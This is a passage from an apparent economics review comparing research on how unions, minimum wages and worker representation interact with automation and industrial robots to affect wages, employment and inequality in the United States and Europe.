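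To estimate how unions affect pay at non-union employers, Fortin and colleagues compared non-union workers in states and industries with different rates of union membership. Where membership was one percentage point higher, non-union wages were typically 0.11 to 0.15% higher. The gain was largest in the lower middle of the pay scale, while wages near the top were lower. With these spillovers included, changes in unionization account for 40% of the growth in the gap between middle and top earners among men, compared with 20% without them. The researchers attribute 53% of the rise in men's wage inequality between 1979 and 2017, and 28% of the rise in women's, to changes in the two institutions.

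The doubling depends on comparisons that new technology could distort. Suppose new equipment leads the unionised steel plants in one state to close, and the laid-off workers compete for jobs at other metalworking firms there. Union membership and non-union pay would both fall, and the method may count the fall in pay as an effect of weaker unions. Fortin and colleagues allow for steady trends in each state and industry, but not for every sudden change. They had hoped to use new laws in Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin that weakened unions for political reasons, but the samples were too small to give a clear answer.

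The estimated spillovers have much the same pattern across the pay scale as the direct effects of union membership, although the two were calculated in very different ways. This supports the view that unions caused them, since we would expect that pattern if non-union firms were copying union pay scales, and an unrelated shock would be less likely to produce it.

### Measuring the tasks that machines took over

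Acemoglu and Restrepo study the same decades, but they measure automation and treat institutions as one of the alternative explanations. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), they estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure. They divide workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as schooling, age and sex, and relate the change in each group's pay to its "task displacement", the share of its work that machines are likely to have taken over.

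Nobody recorded those tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them. Automation lowers an industry's labour share and mostly affects routine jobs, in which people follow set procedures. In the article's supplement, they therefore multiply three numbers for each industry: the share of the group's wages that comes from the industry, the fall in the industry's labour share, and how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs compared with the average worker there. They then add up the results across industries.

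Suppose a group of workers earns 40% of its wages in car manufacturing, where the labour share fell by 20%, and the rest in industries where the labour share did not change. If the group is one and a half times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average car worker, its task displacement is 0.4 × 20% × 1.5, or 12%. A group with the same industries but half the average concentration has a displacement of 4%. If pay fell much more in the first group than in the second, and the same pattern held across hundreds of groups, automation would be a plausible cause.

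However, an industry's labour share can also fall because workers lost bargaining power. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeat the calculation with only the part of the fall that they can link to automation. They also control for each group's exposure to falling labour shares in general, so that they compare routine workers with other workers. In a working paper with the same title (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), they conclude that neither the decline of unions nor rising market power appears to have played a major role.

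Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate can be consistent with that of Fortin and colleagues, who attribute more than half of the rise in wage inequality among men to institutions, because the two measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups' average pay rose faster than others'. DiNardo and colleagues found that 43% of the rise in the variance of wages in the 1980s occurred within groups of people with similar schooling and experience, and that institutions explained more than 30% of that part for men. Machines might explain why high-school graduates fell behind college graduates, while weaker unions might explain why wages among high-school graduates became more unequal.

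The minimum wage only partly fits this division. It explains none of the growth in the gap between college and high-school graduates among men with 20 to 29 years of experience, and about a tenth of it among young men. But it explains a good deal of the gap between high-school graduates and dropouts, which is also a difference between groups.

Some conflict remains over the role of unions. Routine manual workers were the most exposed to machines and had also been among the best protected by unions. When two causes affect the same people at the same time, a statistical comparison tends to attribute the effect to the one that researchers have measured more accurately. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result is therefore good evidence that automation mattered a lot, but weaker evidence that unions did not.

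Their main comparison also concerns relative pay. The differences between groups would be the same if automation raised everyone's wages by 5% or cut them by 5%. To estimate the effect on wage levels, they need a model of the whole economy in which displaced workers can compete for other people's tasks. In that model, large increases in inequality can accompany modest productivity gains.

### Technology as an alibi

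In a report published by the Economic Policy Institute in March 2024, Bivens and Zipperer reject the search for a technological cause of US wage inequality. They call technology "a convenient alibi" for the people who supported the policies that weakened workers. They say these policies allowed employers to fight unions, left the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerated high unemployment.

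The number of American graduates grew after 1980, and so did their pay advantage over workers without degrees. In a competitive labour market, both can grow together only if demand for graduates rises even faster than their number, so economists concluded that computers had raised that demand. As part of their case, Bivens and Zipperer point out that economists inferred this growth in demand from wages. If employers have power over pay, the gap could also widen because people without degrees lost the means to bargain. Bivens and Zipperer therefore argue that whether economists attribute the gap to technology or institutions depends almost entirely on which model of the labour market they start with.

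Bivens and Zipperer also test the technology explanation against the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity growth accelerated. Most workers' wages grew strongly in those years, for the only time in decades. If rapid technical change were what harmed workers, those years should have been among the worst. They attribute the wage growth to low unemployment, which forced employers to compete for staff.

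The episode refutes the idea that fast technical progress must hold wages down. It gives less support to the view that unions and labour law decide the outcome, because union membership was still falling. Less educated workers gained, but the gap between them and graduates widened. In the institute's own figures, graduates earned about 58% more than similar people without degrees in 1995 and about 63% more in 2000. Productivity growth may also have raised wages directly, as believers in the productivity bandwagon would expect. Bivens and Zipperer can also cite 2021 to 2023, when a shortage of workers narrowed the gap between graduates and others.

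Other figures in the report are evidence against computers being the main cause of recent inequality. The graduate advantage rose from about 35% in 1979 to 63% in 2000, but only to 67% by 2023, even though computers had spread much further. In each decade from 1940 to 1980, 12 to 13% of employment shifted between occupations, compared with about 6% per decade after 2000. Productivity also grew slowly after 2007, at about 1.5% a year.

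These figures weaken the older theory that computers favour graduates more than they weaken Acemoglu and Restrepo's. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation can lower some groups' pay while hardly raising productivity. A count of occupations also misses tasks that disappear from jobs whose names stay the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure displacement mainly from industries and routine work, so they do not infer it from the wages they want to explain.

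Bivens and Zipperer come closest to the institutional claim when they discuss the electronic recorders in long-distance lorries. Companies first installed these to check that drivers were resting, but some now use them to avoid paying for time when a lorry is not moving. Drivers could use the same records to show that they had spent hours queuing at a port and should be paid for them. Bivens and Zipperer think the Teamsters, the drivers' union, would have been strong enough in the 1950s to reject the employers' way of using the recorders. The example clearly illustrates how one machine might have opposite effects under different institutions, although the union's victory is hypothetical.

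In *Inequality and Technology* (2024), a presentation at the Brookings Institution, Bivens argues that faster technical progress helps typical American workers, other things being equal, and that bargaining power is the main influence on inequality. If technology helps workers regardless of who has the power, then institutions add to or subtract from its effect without changing it, whereas the lorry example implies that they change the effect itself.

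### Workers' lost rents

In *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance* (2020), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers put declining worker power at the centre of their account of the whole American economy. They argue that workers in unions, large firms and high-paying industries used to receive a substantial part of their employers' rents, and that much of this extra pay has gone to shareholders. A loss of worker power would mean higher profits and a lower labour share. It would also allow unemployment to stay low without setting off inflation, because workers would no longer demand large raises.

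Many economists had instead blamed employers' growing power, which they attributed, for example, to fewer firms competing for customers or staff. In a press release on work by Bivens and the economist Heidi Shierholz, EPI similarly argues that employers' power has been strong but roughly constant, while workers' power has collapsed. This matters for policy because breaking up large companies would not by itself restore a union.

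One objection to this account is that workers' rents could have fallen for several reasons. Managers might have used new laws and shareholder pressure to cut the pay of people who kept their jobs. Imports might also have closed the factories that paid best, or firms might have automated the best-paid tasks. In each case the extra pay disappears and union membership probably falls too. Stansbury and Summers would need to separate these possibilities to show that workers' power declined independently of technology.

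Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have the most reason to automate jobs with large rents, which fits the last possibility. They estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980, and that about a fifth of that effect came from lost rents. Most of automation's effect would therefore have occurred even if no job had paid rents.

Rents nevertheless affect jobs through an interaction between machines and bargaining, and this works against organised workers. As in the earlier example of the £55 machine, the worker who has bargained for higher pay loses the job, while the lower-paid worker keeps theirs. The same job loss can be counted as a decline in union power or as automation, depending on whether a researcher measures union membership or the number of machines.

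### Why the shares need not add up

If technology and institutions interact, even perfect data would not give a single correct share of the rise in inequality to each. Suppose graduates earned $20 a day more than other workers in 1980, when unions were strong and a particular machine did not yet exist. Today unions are weak, firms use the machine everywhere, and the gap is $40. The table also includes two situations that never occurred, and all the figures are invented.

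| | Strong unions | Weak unions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the machine | $20 | $26 |
| With the machine | $24 | $40 |

If an economist starts from today's economy and removes the machine first, the gap falls from $40 to $26. The machine then accounts for $14 of the $20 increase, or 70%, and the decline of unions accounts for the remaining 30%. If another economist restores the unions first, the gap falls to $24, so the decline of unions accounts for $16, or 80%, and the machine accounts for 20%. Both calculations are correct, but if each economist published only the share for the cause they removed first, the two shares would add up to 150%.

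If we start from 1980 instead, the machine alone adds $4 and weak unions alone add $6. The other $10 appears only when both are present, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could occur gives 45% for the machine and 55% for weak unions, but the equal split of the $10 is a convention rather than an empirical finding.

If the $24 in the table were $34, the machine would add $14 whether unions were strong or weak, so there would be no interaction. The economist who removes the machine first would still report 70% for technology and 30% for unions. The same published shares therefore fit both an economy in which unions greatly reduce the harm a machine does and one in which they have no effect on it.

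DiNardo and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the order in which they considered each factor. When they considered supply and demand first and institutions last, the share of men's rising inequality attributed to unions grew from 14% to 21%. The two institutions together still accounted for about 38%, so the minimum wage's share fell from 25% to about 17%. Their explanation is that fewer people would have depended on the minimum wage if demand for less skilled workers had not fallen.

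Under that explanation, the weaker minimum wage did more damage because demand for low-paid workers had also fallen, possibly because of new technology. But DiNardo and colleagues had to calculate what would have happened with the old demand or the old minimum wage, and their results depend partly on their assumptions. The stability of the 38% is also only partly reassuring, since they never removed technology as a cause.

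American history since 1980 provides only two of the table's four figures, the $20 and the $40. The size of the interaction also depends on the $24 and the $26, which economists can estimate only from places where machines arrived while unions stayed strong, or where unions weakened before machines arrived.

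## Comparing countries: robots under strong and weak unions

Industrial robots spread from the 1990s both in rich countries where unions stayed strong and in those where they were weak. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts robots by the same rules everywhere, so researchers can compare their effects across countries.

### American and German regions

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. The federation counts robots by industry rather than by place, so they estimated each zone's robots from its mix of industries, much as Collins and Niemesh did for unions. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan puts the loss within a zone at six jobs per robot. Frey cites a figure of 3.3, which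 is lower because it includes the benefit that cheaper goods bring to the rest of the country.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, repeated the exercise for 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Strong demand for German goods might have raised both employment and robot purchases, so they used robot purchases in the same industries of other rich countries as an instrument. Each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that serve other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies. Total employment and average wages hardly changed. The margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a fall in the employment rate as large as the American one. The separate figures for manufacturing and other jobs are less certain, because neither is clearly different from zero under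 the stricter of the study's two methods.

German social security records track people from job to job, so they show who bore the loss in manufacturing. People who already worked in a factory in 1994 were more likely to be in the same plant twenty years later if their district had more robots. About three quarters of this extra employment was in a new occupation, and those who stayed tended to move into better-paid, less routine work. Workers who had to leave their plant earned less afterwards, and their earnings did not easily recover. Robots hardly changed average earnings, but they opened an earnings gap between similar workers who kept their employer and those who did not.

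Plants also hired fewer young people. More young people started in services instead, and in districts with many robots a larger share took degrees and a smaller share took apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have gained in the long run.

They then divided the districts by union density in 1993, before most of the robots arrived. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on manufacturing jobs, as a percentage of the district's manufacturing employment in 1994.

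| People in manufacturing in 2014 | All districts | More unionised | Less unionised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the same plant as in 1994 | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| In a different manufacturing plant | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Came from other sectors, regions or joblessness | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

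Robots eliminated almost three times as many manufacturing jobs in less unionised German districts as in more unionised ones. Their effect in keeping workers at their old plants was twice as large in the more unionised districts, as we would expect if unions make dismissals expensive. But more than half of the difference in total job losses comes from young entrants, whose losses were smaller where unions were stronger. On these figures, German unions did not protect their members at the expense of newcomers.

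This comparison comes close to the test the dispute needs, because both halves of the country had the same machines and national labour law, and Dauth and colleagues measured union strength in advance. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle the dispute. The totals differ by 0.50, and if the two halves are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6, so chance could easily have produced it. Dauth and colleagues also do not claim that unions caused the difference. They use union density as a sign of how well a district protects its workers in general, and the districts may differ in other ways.

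### What else differs between the two countries

Germany and the United States also differ in their exports, their vocational training and how early their firms bought robots. With only two countries to compare, any of these differences could explain the contrast in employment as well as union strength does.

Exports are a serious rival explanation. In Germany, the new service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, while robots in other industries displaced workers without creating comparable work in the surrounding economy. German carmakers sell worldwide, so a fall in their costs can greatly increase their sales and their orders from local suppliers.

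The effect of robots also varies for reasons other than unions. Antón, Klenert and colleagues (2022), in *The labour market impact of robotisation in Europe*, found that robots mostly had a small negative effect on regional employment between 1995 and 2005, and a positive one between 2005 and 2015. Union density fell in most of Europe over those years, so stronger unions can hardly explain the improvement. Antón and colleagues warn that whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the countries, the period and the statistical model. A country's wealth may matter as well, since firms save less by replacing people where wages are low. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) cites research that linked robots to a shrinking share of routine manual jobs in high-income countries, but not in emerging or transition economies.

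Comparisons between regions can also miss the effects of national institutions. Suppose a union negotiates one wage for the whole metal industry. If robots weaken the union's position, pay falls equally in districts with many robots and in districts with none, so a comparison of the two will show no effect on wages. The wage effects found in Germany may be small partly because such agreements spread losses and gains across the country.

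### Studies that test the interaction

In *Robots and Unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) compared 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019. They divided each country's workforce into 18 groups by sex, age and education, and tracked the share of each group that worked in industry (manufacturing, mining and utilities). They then tested whether the relationship between the number of robots and this share was different in countries with high union density.

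In their main estimate, one more robot per thousand workers changes the industrial share by 1.52 − 0.036 × D percentage points, where D is the country's average union density in per cent. The effect is positive below a density of about 42% and negative above it. The table applies this formula, and their corresponding estimates for particular groups, to countries with densities of 15% and 60%.

| Group | Union density of 15% | Union density of 60% |
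|---|---:|---:|
| All workers | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Aged 18 to 34 | +0.9 | −2.6 |
| Aged 35 to 54 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Lower secondary education | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| University or other tertiary degree | +1.2 | +0.4 |

Robots go with fewer industrial jobs where unions are strong and more where they are weak, the opposite of what Frey, Acemoglu and Johnson would lead us to expect. Haapanala and colleagues' explanation is that unions defend insiders, who already have jobs, and employers respond by hiring fewer outsiders. They describe older workers and graduates as the main beneficiaries of robots in strongly unionised countries. In the table, both groups gain there while the others lose, but they gain more where unions are weak.

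Strongly unionised countries may also have had more industrial jobs to lose. Among the least educated workers, the predicted share in industry starts at about 21% in strongly unionised countries and 16% in weakly unionised ones. Where robots increased fastest, it is 18 to 19% in both. For this group, robots seem to have removed an advantage that came with strong unions, without leaving workers worse off than in weakly unionised countries. Among people under 35, however, the share in industry where robots increased fastest was almost twice as high in weakly unionised countries as in strongly unionised ones.

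The difference may have little to do with unions. The weakly unionised countries include Hungary and Poland, where foreign manufacturers built new factories during these years, bringing robots and jobs at the same time. Low wages and access to the European market could have attracted them even if unions had been strong. Comparing only western countries would be a fairer test, though with a smaller sample.

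The results for unemployment raise similar doubts. One more robot per thousand workers is associated with a fall in unemployment of about 2.6 percentage points where union density is 15%, and 0.9 points where it is 60%. Such large falls are hard to attribute to robots, because firms tend to buy machines when business is good and unemployment is falling anyway. Haapanala and colleagues tried to correct for this by using robot numbers in six technologically similar countries as an instrument, and the unemployment results were no longer statistically significant. The decline in industrial jobs among the young and the less educated held up best.

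Leibrecht, Scharler and Zhoufu (2023), in *Automation and unemployment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted 37 countries into four types by whether unions were strong and whether bargaining was coordinated, meaning that unions and employers in different industries align their pay agreements. More automation went with higher unemployment where collective bargaining was weak. The link was weaker in coordinated systems, especially for workers with medium skills, whose jobs economists often consider easiest to automate. The researchers found no sign that unions had protected insiders at the expense of outsiders.

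The difference might arise partly because Leibrecht and colleagues looked at coordination as well as union membership. Acemoglu, who prefers sector-wide bargaining, would expect coordination to matter. But the choice of measure does not explain the whole difference. When Haapanala and colleagues replaced union density with five types of bargaining system, graduates still did best relative to other workers in the most coordinated countries, including the Nordic ones and Germany.

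Part of the conflict disappears if young people whom factories do not hire find work in services, as they did in Germany. Industrial employment among the young can then fall without raising unemployment. But this does not explain the results for weakly unionised countries, where one set of estimates links robots to lower unemployment and the other links them to higher unemployment. The countries and periods overlap, so differences in statistical method probably account for much of the disagreement. Neither result reliably shows how unions change the effect of robots on unemployment.

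Unions may also affect what kind of job people have. Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, studied 13 EU countries between 2006 and 2018. Robots increased the share of workers in atypical jobs, mainly part-time or temporary jobs held by people who wanted full-time or permanent ones. Software and databases had no clear effect. Higher union density reduced the effect of robots. In Germany, Sweden and Belgium, new technology was associated with fewer atypical jobs. Lewandowski and Szymczak estimate that the share in Sweden and Belgium would have been 1 to 1.5 percentage points higher without their high union density.

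Here the interaction favours strong unions, and the effect again changes sign. But a count of atypical jobs leaves out people who have no job. Young people often start on temporary contracts, so if unionised firms respond to robots by hiring fewer young people, the share of insecure jobs may fall even though no one is better off. Haapanala and colleagues and Lewandowski and Szymczak could then be describing the same behaviour, the former among people who were not hired and the latter among those who were.

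| Study | Outcome | Effect of robots where unions or bargaining are weak | Effect where they are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauth and colleagues | Manufacturing jobs in German districts | Larger fall | Smaller fall |
| Haapanala and colleagues | Industrial employment | Rise | Fall, mainly among the young and less educated |
| Haapanala and colleagues | Unemployment | Larger fall | Smaller fall |
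| Leibrecht and colleagues | Unemployment | Rise | Weaker link in coordinated systems |
| Lewandowski and Szymczak | Share of atypical jobs | Rise | Smaller rise, or a fall |

### Do strong unions lead firms to buy more robots?

These studies measure the effect of each robot, but institutions such as unions may also influence how many robots firms buy. Dauth and colleagues found that a robot displaced about half as many manufacturing workers in Germany as in the United States. If German institutions had also led firms to install twice as many robots as they otherwise would have, the smaller effect per robot would not have reduced the total number of manufacturing jobs lost.

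Firms in similar countries buy very different numbers of robots. In 2013, carmakers had about 40 robots per thousand employees in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea, although robot prices differ little between countries. In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2020) tested whether labour institutions in 1994 predicted how many robots 53 countries added between 1995 and 2013. He controlled for income, population, schooling, the existing number of robots, and ageing, which may encourage automation by making workers scarce.

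By his estimates, a country at the top of an index of employee representation added about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers than one at the bottom. This is a large difference, since the average country had only 0.45 robots per thousand workers in 2013. Constitutional rights to organise, bargain and strike added about 0.5 robots per thousand workers. Of the variation between countries that his model could explain, institutions accounted for 10 to 34%, depending on the measure, and ageing accounted for somewhat more.

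Presidente thinks firms buy robots to avoid sharing their profits with workers. If so, they should buy the most robots where they are most exposed to hold-up, the risk that workers claim part of the return on a machine once the firm has paid for it. That risk is greater when the firm cannot easily resell its equipment. Presses that stamp car bodies are of little use outside the car industry, whereas a builder can easily sell a lorry. Presidente measured how hard equipment is to resell by how rarely firms in each American industry bought it second-hand, and then left the United States out of the comparison of countries.

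In industries whose equipment was unusually hard to resell (one standard deviation above the average), labour-friendly institutions were associated with an additional 0.2 to 0.4 robots per thousand workers each year. But in countries whose constitutions protected labour rights, total investment per worker in these industries was about a quarter lower than one would expect from each country's other industries. Both results fit the theory that when workers have strong bargaining power, firms invest less in machines that need workers and more in machines that replace them.

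This test compares industries within each country, so it controls for national differences that affect all industries equally, but not for those that affect only some. Car manufacturing has the most robots and some of the equipment that is hardest to resell. A country that happened to have both protective labour laws and a successful car industry would show the same pattern, even if its carmakers had bought robots only because they were growing.

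Union density, the measure most studies use, is a poor predictor of robot use. It explains almost none of the variation between the 46 countries that have data on every measure, and it has no clear link with robot use in industries whose equipment is hard to resell. Among OECD countries alone, density 25 percentage points higher, roughly the gap between the United States and Italy, goes with 0.3 more robots per thousand workers. Japan fits the general argument poorly, because its carmakers use as many robots as those in France, although union agreements cover fewer than a fifth of the country's workers.

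Strikes are a more direct sign of conflict between firms and workers. Presidente compared industries that had many strikes before 1995 with those that had few, and followed their robot purchases as robots became cheaper. He had robot prices for only a few countries, so he used the price of American semiconductors. When it fell by 10%, OECD industries in which unusually many workers had gone on strike bought about 60 more robots a year, or 14% of average purchases. The number of strikes and the total days lost gave similar results, but the days lost per striking worker did not.

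*The robots strike back* (2026), published in the journal Transfer, found no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves predicted the use of robots across 14 European countries between 1992 and 2017. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries with liberal industrial relations, where the law and national agreements regulate bargaining relatively little, but with slower adoption in more regulated and cooperative systems.

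An employer in a liberal system may respond to a strike by looking for machines to replace workers who might strike again. Where workers have a say in how the firm introduces machines, an employer may need their cooperation to automate, and a strike suggests that this cooperation has broken down. This supports Acemoglu's argument that the form of a union matters as well as its strength. However, strikes may have different causes in the two systems. If workers in cooperative countries strike mainly when their industry is in trouble, its firms may buy few robots because they have little money to invest.

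### Robots as a cause of union decline

Using many robots could also weaken unions, in which case the comparisons above partly reflect the effect of robots on unions. Researchers could not easily check this, because most European countries publish only a national figure for union membership. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, therefore estimated the share of workers in unions by region and industry in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. They used surveys to predict how likely each type of person was to join a union, based on age, sex, education, job, industry and region, and then used census data to count the people of each type.

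Union density fell in regions with more exposure to robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation reduced density by about a third of a standard deviation, after allowing for lasting differences between regions and for changes that affected a whole country in a given year. Employment had moved from industries with many union members to industries with few, but there was no clear evidence that workers in the most automated industries had left their unions.

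In a hypothetical region, 40% of employees work in manufacturing, where union density is 50%, and the rest work in services, where it is 20%. Overall density is 32%. If robots move a tenth of all employees from manufacturing to services, and density within each sector stays the same, overall density falls to 29%, even though no individual union has become less popular. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* explains that factories are easier to organise because they tend to be large and to offer stable jobs, while shops, hotels and care services have smaller workplaces and high staff turnover.

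This finding differs from the theory that new technology breaks up unions because skilled members leave them. Such departures should reduce union density within industries, and Agnolin and colleagues see little sign of that. The finding also makes Germany's experience look less favourable. Growth in service jobs kept total employment stable there, but it may also have moved workers out of the unions that could have bargained over later technology. Robots could therefore do little harm to employment at first and still leave workers with less power later.

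The effect of robots on unions biases the other studies to different degrees. Dauth and colleagues and Presidente measured institutions in 1993 and 1994, before most of the robots arrived. Haapanala and colleagues used each country's average union density over the whole period, which the robots may have lowered. This bias would make strong unions look more protective than they were, so it cannot explain why industrial jobs fell more under strong unions.

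In Presidente's study, the bias would hide a link between strong unions and robot purchases. If robots reduce union membership, countries that buy many robots will tend to have weaker unions afterward, even if strong unions caused the purchases. He tried to correct for this by using the origins of each country's legal system, since workers usually have more bargaining power under civil law than under English common law. With this correction, the estimated effect of unions on robot purchases became larger. But legal traditions also influence credit, competition and contract enforcement, all of which affect investment. Presidente acknowledges that his corrections do not solve every problem.

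### Many workers, few countries

Large datasets can make these comparisons look more precise than they are. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) uses data on 24.5 million workers and measures bargaining coverage as well as union density, so it can compare very similar people in different places. But it covers only 15 countries, and therefore only 15 sets of national institutions. If three or four strongly unionised countries also have good technical schools or successful exporters, we could not tell whether the unions, the schools or the exporters matter, even with a million more workers from each country.

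Researchers can remove lasting differences between countries by looking only at changes within each one. This accounts for Germany having long had more industrial jobs than Britain, but not for the possibility that German firms respond differently to a new robot because they export more. To rule that out, a study would have to let the effect of robots vary with exports, training, wages and the mix of industries as well as with unions. Fifteen or even thirty countries are too few to separate so many influences.

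Union density is also a poor guide to what unions can do. In France few employees belong to a union, yet collective agreements cover almost all of them. In Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, unions help to run unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to join apart from bargaining. Lewandowski and Szymczak find that high density protected workers in Sweden and Belgium from insecure jobs, but the insurance may account for part of that protection by allowing people to refuse bad offers.

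Robot counts have a similar weakness, since a small robot that packs boxes counts as much as one that welds car bodies. If firms in strongly unionised countries tend to buy larger or more advanced robots, part of the apparent effect of unions will come from the robots themselves.

Institutions also change slowly. Union density shifts over decades, and the gaps between countries last even longer. Most of these studies therefore compare countries such as Sweden and Poland, though it would be more useful to compare Sweden with itself under a different labour law.

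## Reforms within countries: labour law and taxes

A reform can change one institution while a country's schools, exporters and machines stay the same. If one American state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not, economists can compare how many robots similar factories a few miles apart buy under the different laws. Far fewer other differences could explain the result than if they compared Sweden with Poland.

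Such comparisons also have limits. A factory in a state that acts alone still competes with factories elsewhere that pay the old wage, which would not be true after a national reform. Most reforms are small, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States adopted German labour law as a whole. Researchers usually follow firms for only a few years, and new kinds of machine may take longer to develop. Most researchers measure which machines firms buy, but only a few also measure how those machines affect workers.

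### Minimum wages and automatable jobs

In theory, a higher minimum wage may lead a firm to replace low-paid workers or to buy equipment that makes them worth the higher wage.

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used American household surveys from 1980 to 2015 to look for evidence of machines replacing workers. They scored each occupation by how much routine work it involves compared with manual and abstract work, and called a job automatable if its occupation scored in the top third. Machinists and typesetters score high, and bus drivers score low. By this measure, about 30% of the jobs held by people with no more than a high-school diploma were automatable.

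They estimate that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces that share by about 1%, for example from 30% to 29.7%. In manufacturing the reduction is 1.8%, which would take the average share from 41% to a little over 40%. These changes are small, but after a rise in the minimum wage, low-skilled workers in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work or in a worse job, especially the oldest and youngest, women and black workers. Some higher-skilled workers in the same industries had better prospects, perhaps because employers needed people to maintain the new machines.

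However, Lordan and Neumark did not observe machines, and a routine job can also disappear because the employer moves it abroad or because customers buy less when prices rise. They discuss research from about the same time in which Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found losses in routine office and service jobs but none in routine manual ones. Economists therefore disagree even about which kind of routine work is at risk.

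In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used import records to see when American manufacturers first bought robots from abroad, and linked those records to census data for 1992 to 2021. When the minimum wage rose by 10%, firms became about 8% more likely to adopt robots. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 firms would have adopted robots without the increase, about 11 would with it.

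The sample had roughly 240,000 firms (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). A stricter comparison of firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border gave almost the same result, 8.4%, so a general difference between high-wage and low-wage states is unlikely to explain it. But the sample contains only single-plant firms, which leaves out the big carmakers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure changes in employment.

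Studies of other countries support the same conclusion. Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, and Lichtenberg reports that medium-sized and large firms there then used more robots, mostly in industries with many routine manual workers. Researchers found similar responses in China between 2008 and 2012 and in Germany after it introduced a national minimum wage in 2015.

Fast food is an exception. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022), in *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, collected data on wages and Big Mac prices from almost every McDonald's in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants where the minimum wage rose installed touch-screen ordering no faster than others. They passed nearly the whole cost on to customers. They could do this because their local competitors faced the same law, whereas a factory that sells across the country would lose orders to factories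 in other states. A large chain may also decide centrally when to install new equipment, in which case the local minimum wage would hardly affect the timing.

Minimum wages may influence invention too. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how Amrita Nain and Yan Wang compared patent applications in the two years before and after each minimum-wage increase between 1987 and 2017. They identified automation patents by searching for words such as "robot" and "mechanize". Firms based in states with larger increases applied for more automation patents afterwards, but not for more patents of other kinds. Nain and Wang found the same pattern when they compared neighbouring counties in different states, and when they counted only federal increases.

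This is better evidence on invention than the link between poor relief and patents in eighteenth-century England, because the law changed at a known date and other patents serve as a control. But two years is a short time to invent something, so some firms may have been finishing or patenting ideas they already had. A word search also doesn't separate machines that replace less skilled workers from tools that assist them, and Acemoglu expects a wage floor to encourage the tools. The brief offers some evidence of replacement. After minimum-wage increases, a 10% rise in automation patents went with a 1.6 percentage point fall in the share of employment held by workers without any college education who did routine tasks.

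None of these studies shows whether low-paid workers lose overall. Those who keep their jobs earn more, and the robot study leaves out those who lose theirs. Still, in factories at least, higher labour costs seem to lead firms to buy machines that replace workers sooner than they otherwise would.

### When workers have a say over the machines

A union or works council can influence how a firm uses machines as well as what it pays workers. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, about 7% of which used robots. Workplaces with a union, works council or other official body representing employees were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than otherwise similar workplaces without one, and 3.8 points more likely to use software to analyse data.

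Workplaces with a history of strikes do not account for the link between employee representation and automation, as they might if employers were automating to get away from troublesome workers. Belloc and colleagues found the link only where wages are mostly set above the level of the firm, so that a works council has little influence over pay. It disappeared once they took account of how much say employees had over training, the organisation of work and working hours. They suggest that representatives help a firm retrain people and redesign jobs, which makes new equipment more useful.

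Causation could also run the other way, since workers may set up a council because robots are coming. For a better test, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used an Italian law that requires employers with more than 15 staff to accept a representative body if the workers ask for one. Firms with 16 to 20 employees should otherwise be much like firms with 10 to 15, so any sudden difference between the two groups may come from the law.

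| Outcome in 2015–2018 | Difference above the cut-off, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Has a representative body | +9.3 |
| Invested in robots | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Invested in advanced digital tools | +5.7 |
| Invested in computers and related hardware | +2.8 |
| Changed its production process | +5.8 |
| Share of staff in training | +3.5 |

We can learn little from the robot result. Only about 1.3% of the firms in the whole survey had invested in robots, and the margin of error runs from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of two, so representation could have doubled robot purchases or prevented most of them. For digital tools, such as data analysis and networked sensors, the margin of error rules out a fall.

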